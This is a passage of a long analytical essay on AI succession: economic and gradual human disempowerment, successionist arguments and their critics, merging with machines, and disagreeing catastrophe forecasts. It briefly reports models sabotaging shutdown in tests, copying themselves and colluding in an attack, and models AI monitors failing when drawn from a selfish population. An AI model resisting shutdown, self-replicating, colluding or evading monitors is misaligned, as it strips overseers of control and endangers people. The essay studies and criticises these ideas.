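The 20 A ruins the person only if she has to pay it to someone else. If she owns the land and energy that keep her alive, she can go on living there and earn 5 A on top. If she owns twice as much as she needs, she can lease half of it for 20 A and live far better than she did by working. Shares in AI companies could also provide her with income. High prices for land and energy therefore ruin tenants but enrich owners. Most of the world's people own very little, though that is still more than horses, which owned nothing.

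A government could also ban using farmland and household electricity for AI. If the most profitable legal use of these resources then yields 2 A, the person can pay for them out of her 5 A. The country would give up the AI output that the resources could have produced, and countries without such a law might grow faster.

The third remedy is a transfer. The person is 15 A short, and if AI produces 1,000 A for every hour that each person lives, a 1.5% tax on that output would cover the difference. Alaska has run a small version since 1982, paying its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. Alaskans still get the dividend, but its size depends on politics. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,000 to about $1,000 to help close a budget gap.

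With any of these protections, people can lose their economic value and still live comfortably. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects something like this and thinks humans could live on retirement income from what they own, under laws that AI systems also accept. All of this assumes that somebody will keep enforcing the laws for people who no longer contribute anything.

### Gradual disempowerment

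Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that this would last. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot work without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could.

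A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they can refuse to cooperate. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and its security forces did not fire on them, though robots might have. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women, near the end of a war it could not have fought without them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does the work, people lose this hold on institutions and their deliberate control weakens too. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI will supply these more effectively. Losing influence in one area also causes people to lose it in others. Firms that earn most of the money can influence laws, the laws can favour those firms, and a culture produced largely by AI can lead people to accept this. All of this can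 happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power.

The rentier state is a partial precedent. Its government is funded by oil or other natural wealth and so needs little tax from its citizens, though it has still needed human soldiers and officials. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over a longer period, found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence fits the view that a government's independence from taxpayers is dangerous where institutions are already weak, but it does not show that good institutions would decay.

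Redistribution may make people more vulnerable in this respect. A worker who loses her wages and lives on state payments becomes more dependent on the state at a time when it no longer relies on her taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI, although they may get richer. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, which could happen if AI systems outbid them for land and energy. At the extreme, absolute disempowerment could lead to human extinction.

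Mohseni turns the idea that people need leverage into a mathematical model. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and the AI cares only about its own output. If it would lose 30% of that output without human help, it would give people up to 30% of the resources to keep them working, so an arrangement that suits both is possible. If robots and automatic chip factories reduce the loss to 5%, it would offer at most 5%, half of what people need.

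The other source of leverage is the damage people can do. If they could destroy another 8% of the AI's output, the AI might give up as much as 13% to avoid a fight. But if its output grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before, the 8% would shrink to 0.8%, and the total of 5.8% would again be too little. Mohseni draws a parallel with cells, which have generally kept their mitochondria because they need them. But a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* acquired a substitute for what its mitochondria did and then lost them.

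Even while AI depends on people, most people may gain nothing from that dependence. If many groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another. A group that cannot be bypassed does much better. The Dutch company ASML is in that position today because it alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few thousand people could therefore hold the leverage over AI, leaving the rest of humanity dependent on their goodwill.

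The model does not show that any of this will happen. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will depend less on people and be harder for them to hurt as it becomes more capable.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. It points out that any one person already has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against her, but societies seldom do this because people are bad at colluding. The post predicts that AI systems will be no better at colluding, particularly across borders, and argues that there is no reason why checks and balances should not last forever.

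This is a good reply to anyone who expects a worldwide conspiracy of machines, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on one. American farmers replaced their horses without colluding, because each of them found a tractor cheaper. A lone individual is also fairly safe today partly because most voters, police officers and judges are in much the same position, which they would not share with an AI.

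Another objection is that the profits from AI have to go to someone. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal form similar to a company, makes this argument and adds that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. If the profits go to human shareholders, humanity has not lost its wealth, though most people may have lost theirs to a few owners. The right to vote is less reassuring if officials cannot understand or replace the systems they nominally direct. Their authority could become a formality, like that of the British monarch, who must still approve every Act of Parliament, though no monarch has refused since 1708.

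Kings noticed that they were losing power, however, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios leave out this sort of conflict. In his view, they include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that improves them, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, protest and change course, perhaps well before AI is powerful enough to replace them, because merely expecting such AI can be disruptive.

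Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth. But resistance would have to come while people's cooperation still mattered, because a strike by workers whom nobody needs costs their employer nothing. The feedback could also work in people's favour, since they start with nearly all the wealth and all the votes and could use each to protect the other. Kulveit and colleagues show how a decline in human influence could reinforce itself, but they do not show that one has to begin.

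The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if people lost control slowly, they would have time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. Governments did respond to the damage to the ozone layer. They agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and it is recovering. But annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. The post also argues that refusing to hand control to an AI that shared our values and had better judgement could be a grave mistake. Choosing to hand over control would be much less frightening if people could take it back.

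### New machines or altered humans

The word "successor" also leaves open who the successors would be. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, makes two distinctions. The first is between AI that engineers build from scratch and humans who alter themselves, for example by transferring their minds to computers. Engineered AI would be an unrelated lineage that displaces ours, much as an invasive species displaces native ones on an island, while altered humans would continue our own lineage in a very different form. Moravec blurred this distinction when he called robots our offspring.

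The second distinction is between coexistence and replacement, since either kind of successor could live alongside us or take our place. Someone can want posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond ours, to exist without wanting ordinary humans to disappear.

Public statements about AI succession are often vague about what would happen to humans. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for a boot loader. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took this as a wish to replace humanity. Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards. A boot loader usually stays on the disk after startup with nothing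 more to do, which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction.

The same article describes *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which people willingly hand over all power to AI systems they trust. Torres doubts that the handover would be peaceful, because the great majority of people do not want AI to run the world. Torres exaggerates in putting the number of opponents at about 8.3 billion, which is the entire world population, but it is fair to ask how a small group would get everyone else's consent.

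### Whether coexistence would last

Torres considers lasting coexistence "totally implausible", and argues that once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would soon die out because they would have no economic, scientific or political use and would still take up resources. Torres therefore counts many people in the AI industry as favouring extinction even if they don't say so, a classification that depends on this prediction being right. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

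The prediction uses the same reasoning as the example of the 20 A and has the same gap. It gives posthumans a motive to take what we need, but leaves out ownership, law and any concern they might have for us. Powerful societies sometimes leave economically useless people alone. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, perhaps a few hundred hunter-gatherers or fewer, contribute nothing to India's economy, and India forbids outsiders to visit them. But the Great Andamanese on nearby islands numbered several thousand when the British colonised the area in the 1850s, and only about fifty remain.

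Posthumans who had spread across the solar system would also lose almost nothing by leaving humans alone on Earth, which receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for decades, answered this argument in 2024 with the example of the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who will not give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his fortune. The small size of the loss would matter only if posthumans cared about humans at least a little. The loss would also be larger at the start, when all the factories and power stations were still on Earth.

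Torres's two distinctions affect each other. People who had altered themselves would have unaltered parents, friends and perhaps children, and many would want to protect them. AI built from scratch would have no such ties unless developers managed to give it some equivalent. So coexistence looks more likely with altered humans than with new machines, at least for the first few generations.

Keeping AI systems willing to leave resources to humans for much longer is harder. Mohseni considers AI systems that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose the considerate ones leave 10% to humans and the selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take away 30% of their resources, selfish systems lose 15% on average, which is more than the considerate ones give up. If the monitors catch only 30% of them, the average loss is 9%, and the selfish systems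 spread. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, selfishness takes over in the first case too once more than a third of the systems are selfish, because too few honest monitors remain.

Any protection also has to hold every year, because a single failure could cause extinction. If the chance of a fatal breakdown were 0.1% a year, coexistence would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. The odds would be better if the risk fell as the arrangement became established. I think Torres's claim is too strong about the near future and more convincing about the very distant future, though every forecast that far ahead is weak.

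### Merging with machines

Altman's answer is for humans to merge with AI, so that the two are no longer separate sides. In his essay "The Merge" he wrote that humans could end up as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, or could work out how to merge with it successfully. Merging could mean, in his view, anything from putting electrodes in the brain to becoming very close friends with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with our phones. Torres reports that Altman also signed up with Nectome, a company that planned to preserve people's brains, using a procedure that would kill them, in the hope that someone could later turn the brains into software.

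Merging would reduce the conflict only if the human part remained useful. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that people think and act at about 10 bits of information per second, far less than their senses take in. A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much if the brain cannot use the extra speed. Merged humans would then be like the human-computer chess teams of 2005, which were ahead for a while but later did no better than the machine alone. In open competition, an AI that did not have to wait for a human partner would have the advantage.

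Whether humans who merged with AI would count as survivors depends on how they merged. A deaf person with a cochlear implant has obviously survived the operation. If surgeons replaced a patient's brain cells one at a time with artificial ones that worked the same way, she would presumably notice nothing, and it would be hard to say which replacement, if any, had killed her.

Copying a brain into a computer is a more doubtful way to survive. Some philosophers think a person continues wherever her memories and character continue, so she would wake up as software. Others think a person is a living animal, so she would be dead and the software would be a copy that mistakenly remembered being her. The first view has trouble if a company starts two copies, since they cannot both be her. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in such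 cases, and that having one's memories and intentions carry on can be about as good as ordinary survival.

A person who merges with AI could also survive and still lose control. She is a more powerful version of herself if she decides what to do and uses AI to work out how, but she has lost control if the AI part makes every decision and only informs her brain. The two cases might look the same from outside.

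Defining merged people as survivors would not help those who don't want to merge. If only merged people could earn a living, the others would hardly have a free choice. Ordinary humans could even disappear without anyone harming them. If a fifth of each generation merged and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves, a population of eight billion would shrink to one or two people after a hundred generations. In practice, groups that refused to merge and had large families would slow or reverse the decline. The Amish, who reject much modern technology, number about 400,000 in North America and double roughly every twenty years, though they depend on their neighbours letting them keep their land.

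## Whether a superior successor would be a loss

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. Successionists can agree with Tegmark about almost everything that AI will do and still see no reason to stop it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being matters because of its mind, including what it can feel, understand and create. Its species does not matter in itself.
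2. AI successors could have more of these qualities than humans do.
3. A future with more of these qualities is better, whoever has them.
4. The cost to people alive now would be small enough to accept.

Few successionists defend all four claims in public. Most of them emphasise the first two and say little about the cost.

### From Moravec to Shiller

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called intelligent robots the children of our minds and expected them to seek their own fortunes while we, "their aged parents, silently fade away". Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, also compares AIs to children. In a newspaper interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be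 at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats Tegmark's account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Page said that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk wanted to make sure that humans would still exist, and Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who gives a being more or less moral weight solely because of its species. Musk says the argument led him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Tegmark and Musk both disagree with Page, so their accounts may not represent his view fairly.

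The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He assumed that people will one day be able to create artificial creatures with any traits they choose, including traits that make for very good lives. He concluded that we should then engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can support those creatures instead of us.

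Suppose Earth could support either 10 billion people with a well-being of 50 each or 20 billion artificial creatures with a well-being of 90 each. The totals are 500 billion and 1,800 billion. Even if there were only a 30% chance that the creatures felt anything, their expected total would be 540 billion, still more than the human total. But the same reasoning would require replacing the creatures as soon as somebody designed new ones with a well-being of 95. Adding up well-being in this way would justify replacing any population, however well it lived, whenever the replacement had a higher expected total.

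### The "Worthy Successor" symposium

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls his goal a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why we should insist on the old torch if AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences better than any of ours. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, a journalist who attended, described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

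Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

At drinks afterwards, one guest, a biologist, proposed merging humans with AI and then letting the AI direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. Another, a researcher from a major AI company, said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI models learn from human writing and the human spirit would therefore live on. But libraries also preserve human writing, and few people would say humanity had survived if only its libraries were left.

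Samuel calls the view highly influential. The guest list is weak evidence for this, since large companies can easily supply a few curious employees and some guests did not call themselves successionists. But other observers agree that successionists matter. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks they are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on AI workers in San Francisco, found that their motives include belief in a worthy successor and real optimism about humanity's future, according to Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 interview with her.

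### What Musk meant by "boot loader"

Musk sided with humanity against Page, but his October 2026 post about spreading superintelligence to the stars made many people wonder whether he had changed his mind. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted the post as a new version of his 2014 warning that humans might be only a boot loader, except that this role could now count as an achievement.

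People who took it as a wish to replace humanity could point to Musk's earlier remarks in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, analysed the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and concluded that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive" and would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

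Musk's later statements don't fit that reading well. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* ("Elon Musk proposes changing the stories about artificial intelligence") reports that in October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could hardly stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped AI would be nice to us. On 1 December, he told Tablet magazine that humans should not bow out. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the interview, his favourite picture of the future comes from Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. He therefore seems to think that humans will lose control but should not be replaced.

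IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports Musk's argument that humans could serve as a safeguard, since they have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth and nobody knows how robust digital minds will be. This reason for keeping humans is less reassuring, because if they are worth keeping only as a backup, they lose their place once the machines prove reliable.

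### AI systems as children

Sutton makes a fair point with his question about the button: control is not always good. Decent parents let their grown children make their own decisions, and many hope their children will surpass them. He is also right that DNA is not essential, since adoptive parents love children who are not genetically related to them.

However, children usually succeed their parents because the parents grow old and die, not because the children get rid of them. Human societies also have something like Sutton's button, because the police will arrest a man who attacks his neighbours even if his mother objects. Parents can safely do without a button of their own partly because one grown child cannot overpower everybody else.

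Comparing AI systems to our children also conflicts with the claim that only the qualities of a mind matter. A mother who can save only one child from a fire will save her own rather than a more gifted child she doesn't know, and most people think she is right to. If AI deserves our support because it is ours, so do our human descendants. If being ours is irrelevant, calling AI systems our children adds nothing to the argument, which then depends entirely on what the systems are like.

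### Successors that feel nothing

A system's test scores don't show whether its existence is good for it or for anyone else. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) compares two futures in which machines have taken over the galaxy. In one, the machines have hopes, art and political squabbles, and they remember their human forebears fondly. In the other, an AI that feels nothing and only wants to make paperclips has killed everyone and is turning the galaxy into them. Both kinds of machine are far more capable than humans. Alexander could accept the first future but regards the second as a catastrophe, and he expects the default outcome to be somewhere in between.

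He names several things that a successor might lack:

- Consciousness: it may come automatically with intelligence, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us would have it. But it may depend on one particular way of processing information. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and today's AI systems have nothing like them.
- Individuality: Alexander would accept AIs more readily if they were clearly many separate individuals. He is not sure that millions of copies of a GPT model would be more like a nation than a hive mind.
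- Art and curiosity: almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics, but not to make music. Music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and training that ruthlessly pursued one goal could remove it.

Faggella can agree with much of this, since a machine that felt nothing would not carry his flame. He can add that successors might have forms of art or happiness we can't imagine, just as a chimpanzee can't imagine opera. That would answer Alexander's worry about music, but the case for succession would then depend on our being able to tell whether a machine is conscious.

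Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious. A model trained on human writing can describe grief or the taste of coffee whether or not it feels anything, and developers can train the same model to deny having feelings. A model's statements about its feelings are therefore poor evidence either way. If people handed the world over to machines that turned out to be unconscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

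Even someone who wants a conscious successor has little reason to hurry. If its civilisation would last a billion years, a century's delay would shorten that time by one ten-millionth, a tiny loss in return for a better chance of getting the successor right. In 2003 Bostrom made a similar calculation about delays in colonising space. The delay is harder to justify if people might destroy themselves in the meantime. With a 0.1% chance of that each year, the risk over a century is about 10%, and the delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a good successor from, say, 50% to a little over 55%. That still seems a modest improvement to expect from a century of research.

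Some successionists want to develop AI as quickly as possible. In 2022, the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that favours this, called effective accelerationism. He has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". According to Vox, he describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But a trend in nature is not a reason to help it along, just as no one feels obliged to make the stars burn out faster. Page's description of digital life as the "next step" in cosmic evolution has the same weakness, because evolution has no next step that it is supposed to take. It can even remove complex organs, as it did when tapeworms lost the guts their ancestors had.

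### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally, so ignoring a pig's pain because it is a pig resembles ignoring a person's pain because of their race. Page applied the same reasoning to machines.

The charge is fair against anyone who admits that an AI can suffer but thinks its suffering is unimportant because the AI is made of silicon, and unfair to someone who doubts that AI feels anything or simply doesn't want AI to kill them. Tegmark's worry about his son growing up without a useful role does not depend on thinking that machines are worthless.

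Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, defended a preference for humans more directly in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006 after his death. He thought that nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view, but that humans can still be important to one another. People openly give "He's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, and Williams saw no need to justify that reason by listing the person's abilities.

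Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know a great deal about us and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. A person who thinks that species is irrelevant might have to help them. Williams thought the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" Musk says he asked Page almost exactly the same question.

Singer replied that this is a dangerous question because people ask it in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt about their own side look like treason. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours using technology to improve human abilities, also criticised Williams and compared prejudice in favour of humans to racism. Christopher Grau defended Williams against both of them in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016).

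The comparison with racism is the hardest for Williams's side to answer, because a white supremacist could also ask which side you are on. One reply is that racists have usually relied on false claims about other people's intelligence or character, and that their position looks arbitrary without those claims. A preference for humans doesn't have to depend on believing that AI is stupid or wicked. This reply only partly works, because a racist could drop the false claims and keep the preference.

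It seems better to limit what the preference allows. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not steal from the neighbours to pay for it. On this view, people may decide not to build a successor, or refuse to make way for one, but may not torture a conscious AI for fun. Declining to create a being is also very different from killing one that exists, because an AI that was never built cannot be wronged by people's preference for human descendants.

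Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, writes in *why i am not a successionist* that she would prefer a future in which our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if they did so more slowly and with less total well-being than an AI successor could achieve. She thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, but writes that if she didn't, she would be very concerned about how many people who work on AI safety would choose the successor. She agrees that if human extinction were almost inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

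Samuel makes a similar case in Vox. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to Faggella's talk of cosmic questions, because if she is right, there is no neutral standpoint from which AI could rank above us. But it doesn't settle a conflict between humans and conscious AIs that already exist, since the AIs' lives would presumably be valuable to them too.

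### The claims of living people

In Alexander's own alien story, scientists detect a fleet on its way to Earth and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to defend themselves. He says it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

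Alexander thinks the issue is the right to life, liberty and property, which has nothing to do with species. The same right forbids a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, even if all five are more talented than the visitor. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force.

Shiller's argument is compatible with this right because he asks for a small sacrifice from the people alive now, which rules out killing them. His conclusion is much easier to defend if people gradually stop having children and artificial creatures take over after the last humans die of old age. Even then, everyone would have to agree, without government pressure of the kind China used to enforce its one-child policy.

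A gradual end could still harm the people who lived through it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone has become infertile, so that humanity will die out without anyone dying early. He argues that people would lose confidence in much of what they do, because the point of projects such as cancer research depends largely on the people who will come later. Successionists can answer that AI heirs would come later. That might reassure mathematicians, since AI heirs could go on proving theorems, but it would reassure few people who research cures for diseases that only humans get.

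The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave another reason to regret even a peaceful succession. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, he argued that we have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something more valuable. Someone who loves an old town would not want it replaced with a slightly more beautiful one. If Cohen is right, succession could improve the world and still be a loss. But he did not think this reason outweighs everything else, and it doesn't tell us how much better a successor would have to be to justify replacing us.

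### Our own ancestors

The best successionist reply is that we do not mourn our ancestors' change into us. Two million years ago they had much smaller brains and no writing, music or medicine. They are gone, and we do not wish that evolution had stopped with them. It would be odd if every earlier stage should have given way to a better one but ours should last forever. Panickssery discusses a sharper version, in which someone who approves of apes evolving into humans should also approve of an accurate but much faster simulation of the same process.

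Our approval of the result is biased evidence, because we benefited from it. The descendants of conquerors are often glad to live where they do, but this doesn't justify the conquest. AI successors might be just as satisfied with their own rise, however they had treated us.

The speed of the change also matters, because the faster it happens, the more it is something that some people do to others. At 25 years to a generation, two million years of human evolution took 80,000 generations, and in each of them parents raised children very much like themselves. Nobody had to give up their life or home so that humans could have larger brains, although evolution involved many early deaths for other reasons. If AI made a change of that size in 20 years, the same people would be alive at the beginning and the end, and someone would have to decide what happened to them.

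The example does show that it would be unreasonable to insist on keeping humans exactly as they are. Vox notes that farming has already reshaped our jaws. Most of these objections would not apply to a slow change that people chose for themselves and their children, even if it eventually led to beings we would not recognise. Successionists who want this kind of change have a much stronger case than those who would accept a takeover.

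### Why successionism appeals to people

Jan Kulveit suggested in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that the view may spread because it is comforting. People who build AI, or who feel unable to stop it, may suspect that it will end humanity, which is distressing. On his account, beliefs spread more easily if they relieve this distress without requiring people to change what they do, such as the belief that machines will deserve the world more than we do, that humans were never especially good, or that history was always heading this way.

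Kulveit's account is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. People can believe true things because they find them comforting, and opponents of successionism have motives too, since people dislike the thought of being inferior. The account is mainly a reason to give little weight to the fact that many people in AI companies agree that succession would be fine.

Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "successionism" draws attention to a few people who openly welcome replacement by machines and hides others whose plans would also end with humanity's disappearance. Someone who wants everybody to upload their mind to a computer is not usually called a successionist, but that future would have no biological humans either. The warning is useful as long as one still asks how the humans disappear, because choosing to upload is very different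 from dying in a takeover.

Samuel thinks that the average person would find the views at the symposium repugnant. Polls give her some indirect support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. However, the institute campaigns for this position, and the question was about safety, so a person could want proof of safety first and then welcome a successor.

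In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everybody was greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 80%. Most people were apparently thinking of the victims rather than the lost future. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and to about three quarters when the researchers said any survivors would go on to build a wonderful world. The researchers did not ask whether it would be just as good if machines built that world instead.

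## Objections that the framing is speculative or misleading

Critics make two objections to the species framing, which describes advanced AI as a new species that competes with or succeeds humans. Some call it speculative because it depends on things that have not happened. Others call it misleading because it gives people the wrong idea of the AI that exists. A claim can have one fault without the other. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The danger was speculative, and further observations soon ruled it out, but the estimate was not misleading because it matched what astronomers knew at the time. A "fat-free" label on a bag of sweets involves no speculation, but it can mislead people about their diet.

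### Observation and extrapolation

The fear of a successor starts from things that people have observed and extends them a long way:

| Observed by late 2026 | Extrapolated |
|---|---|
| Models finish some software tasks that take a person a week | AI will do everything better than people |
| Some models sabotaged a shutdown in tests | Nobody will be able to switch AI off |
| AI systems copied themselves in research | Copies will spread and evolve without permission |
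| Hundreds of one company's agents attacked Hugging Face together | Systems from many companies will act together against humans |

Extrapolation has a mixed record in AI. *The Problem* (2025), which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that programs playing the board game Go went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The institute expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. Self-driving cars, which can hurt people during practice as Go programs cannot, improved much more slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that they took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe before they could try it in harder conditions.

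The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars were slow to improve because AI needs far more practice than people do, and later systems may need less. That could well be true, but a takeover would still be more like driving than like Go. Even if an AI could practise hacking on isolated computers, it could not rehearse taking over a country without people noticing.

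### Forecasts that disagree

Even forecasters who take superintelligence seriously disagree about when it might arrive. In a conversation reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

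The wording of the question can make an even bigger difference. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

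The survey's questions about extinction had a similar problem. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other researchers estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

People who warn about AI give much higher estimates. Tegmark told CBS News that humans would probably lose control within a few decades if there were an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* ("He risked everything to give a warning"), Kokotajlo gave about a 70% chance that the current course ends in a catastrophe such as extinction. The low figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament.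 Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |
| Tegmark | Humans lose control in the next few decades, if the race is unfettered | "Way above 50%" |
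| Kokotajlo | The current course leads to a catastrophe such as extinction | About 70% |

These numbers describe different events, so some of the disagreement is only apparent. Losing control, for example, need not mean extinction. One person's estimates can also vary. Hinton suggested the 10% as a reasonable figure to give governments, but Bensinger and colleagues also quote him saying in April 2024 that he thinks the existential threat is above 50%.

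Discussion does not seem to narrow the disagreement much. In 2023 the institute asked a group of forecasters worried about AI and a group of sceptics to study each other's arguments for several weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

A gap this large can reverse a policy decision. Suppose a restriction on AI would sacrifice 1% of everything people value and halve the chance of losing all of it. The expected benefit is half that chance, so the restriction is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%. The worried group would expect to gain 10% and lose 1%, while the sceptics would expect to gain 0.06% for the same loss and would reject the restriction.

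### Whether the estimates can guide policy

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that policymakers should not use estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe in cost-benefit calculations. An insurer can price car accidents from a long record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There is no such record or exact model for an AI catastrophe, so every estimate is a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the costs and benefits of a restriction are just as uncertain, because nobody can reliably say what it would cost or even whether it would make a catastrophe less likely.

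*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, so nobody knows the full set of outcomes to divide the probabilities among. It recommends that analysts construct detailed scenarios of plausible catastrophes before estimating the losses and probability of each.

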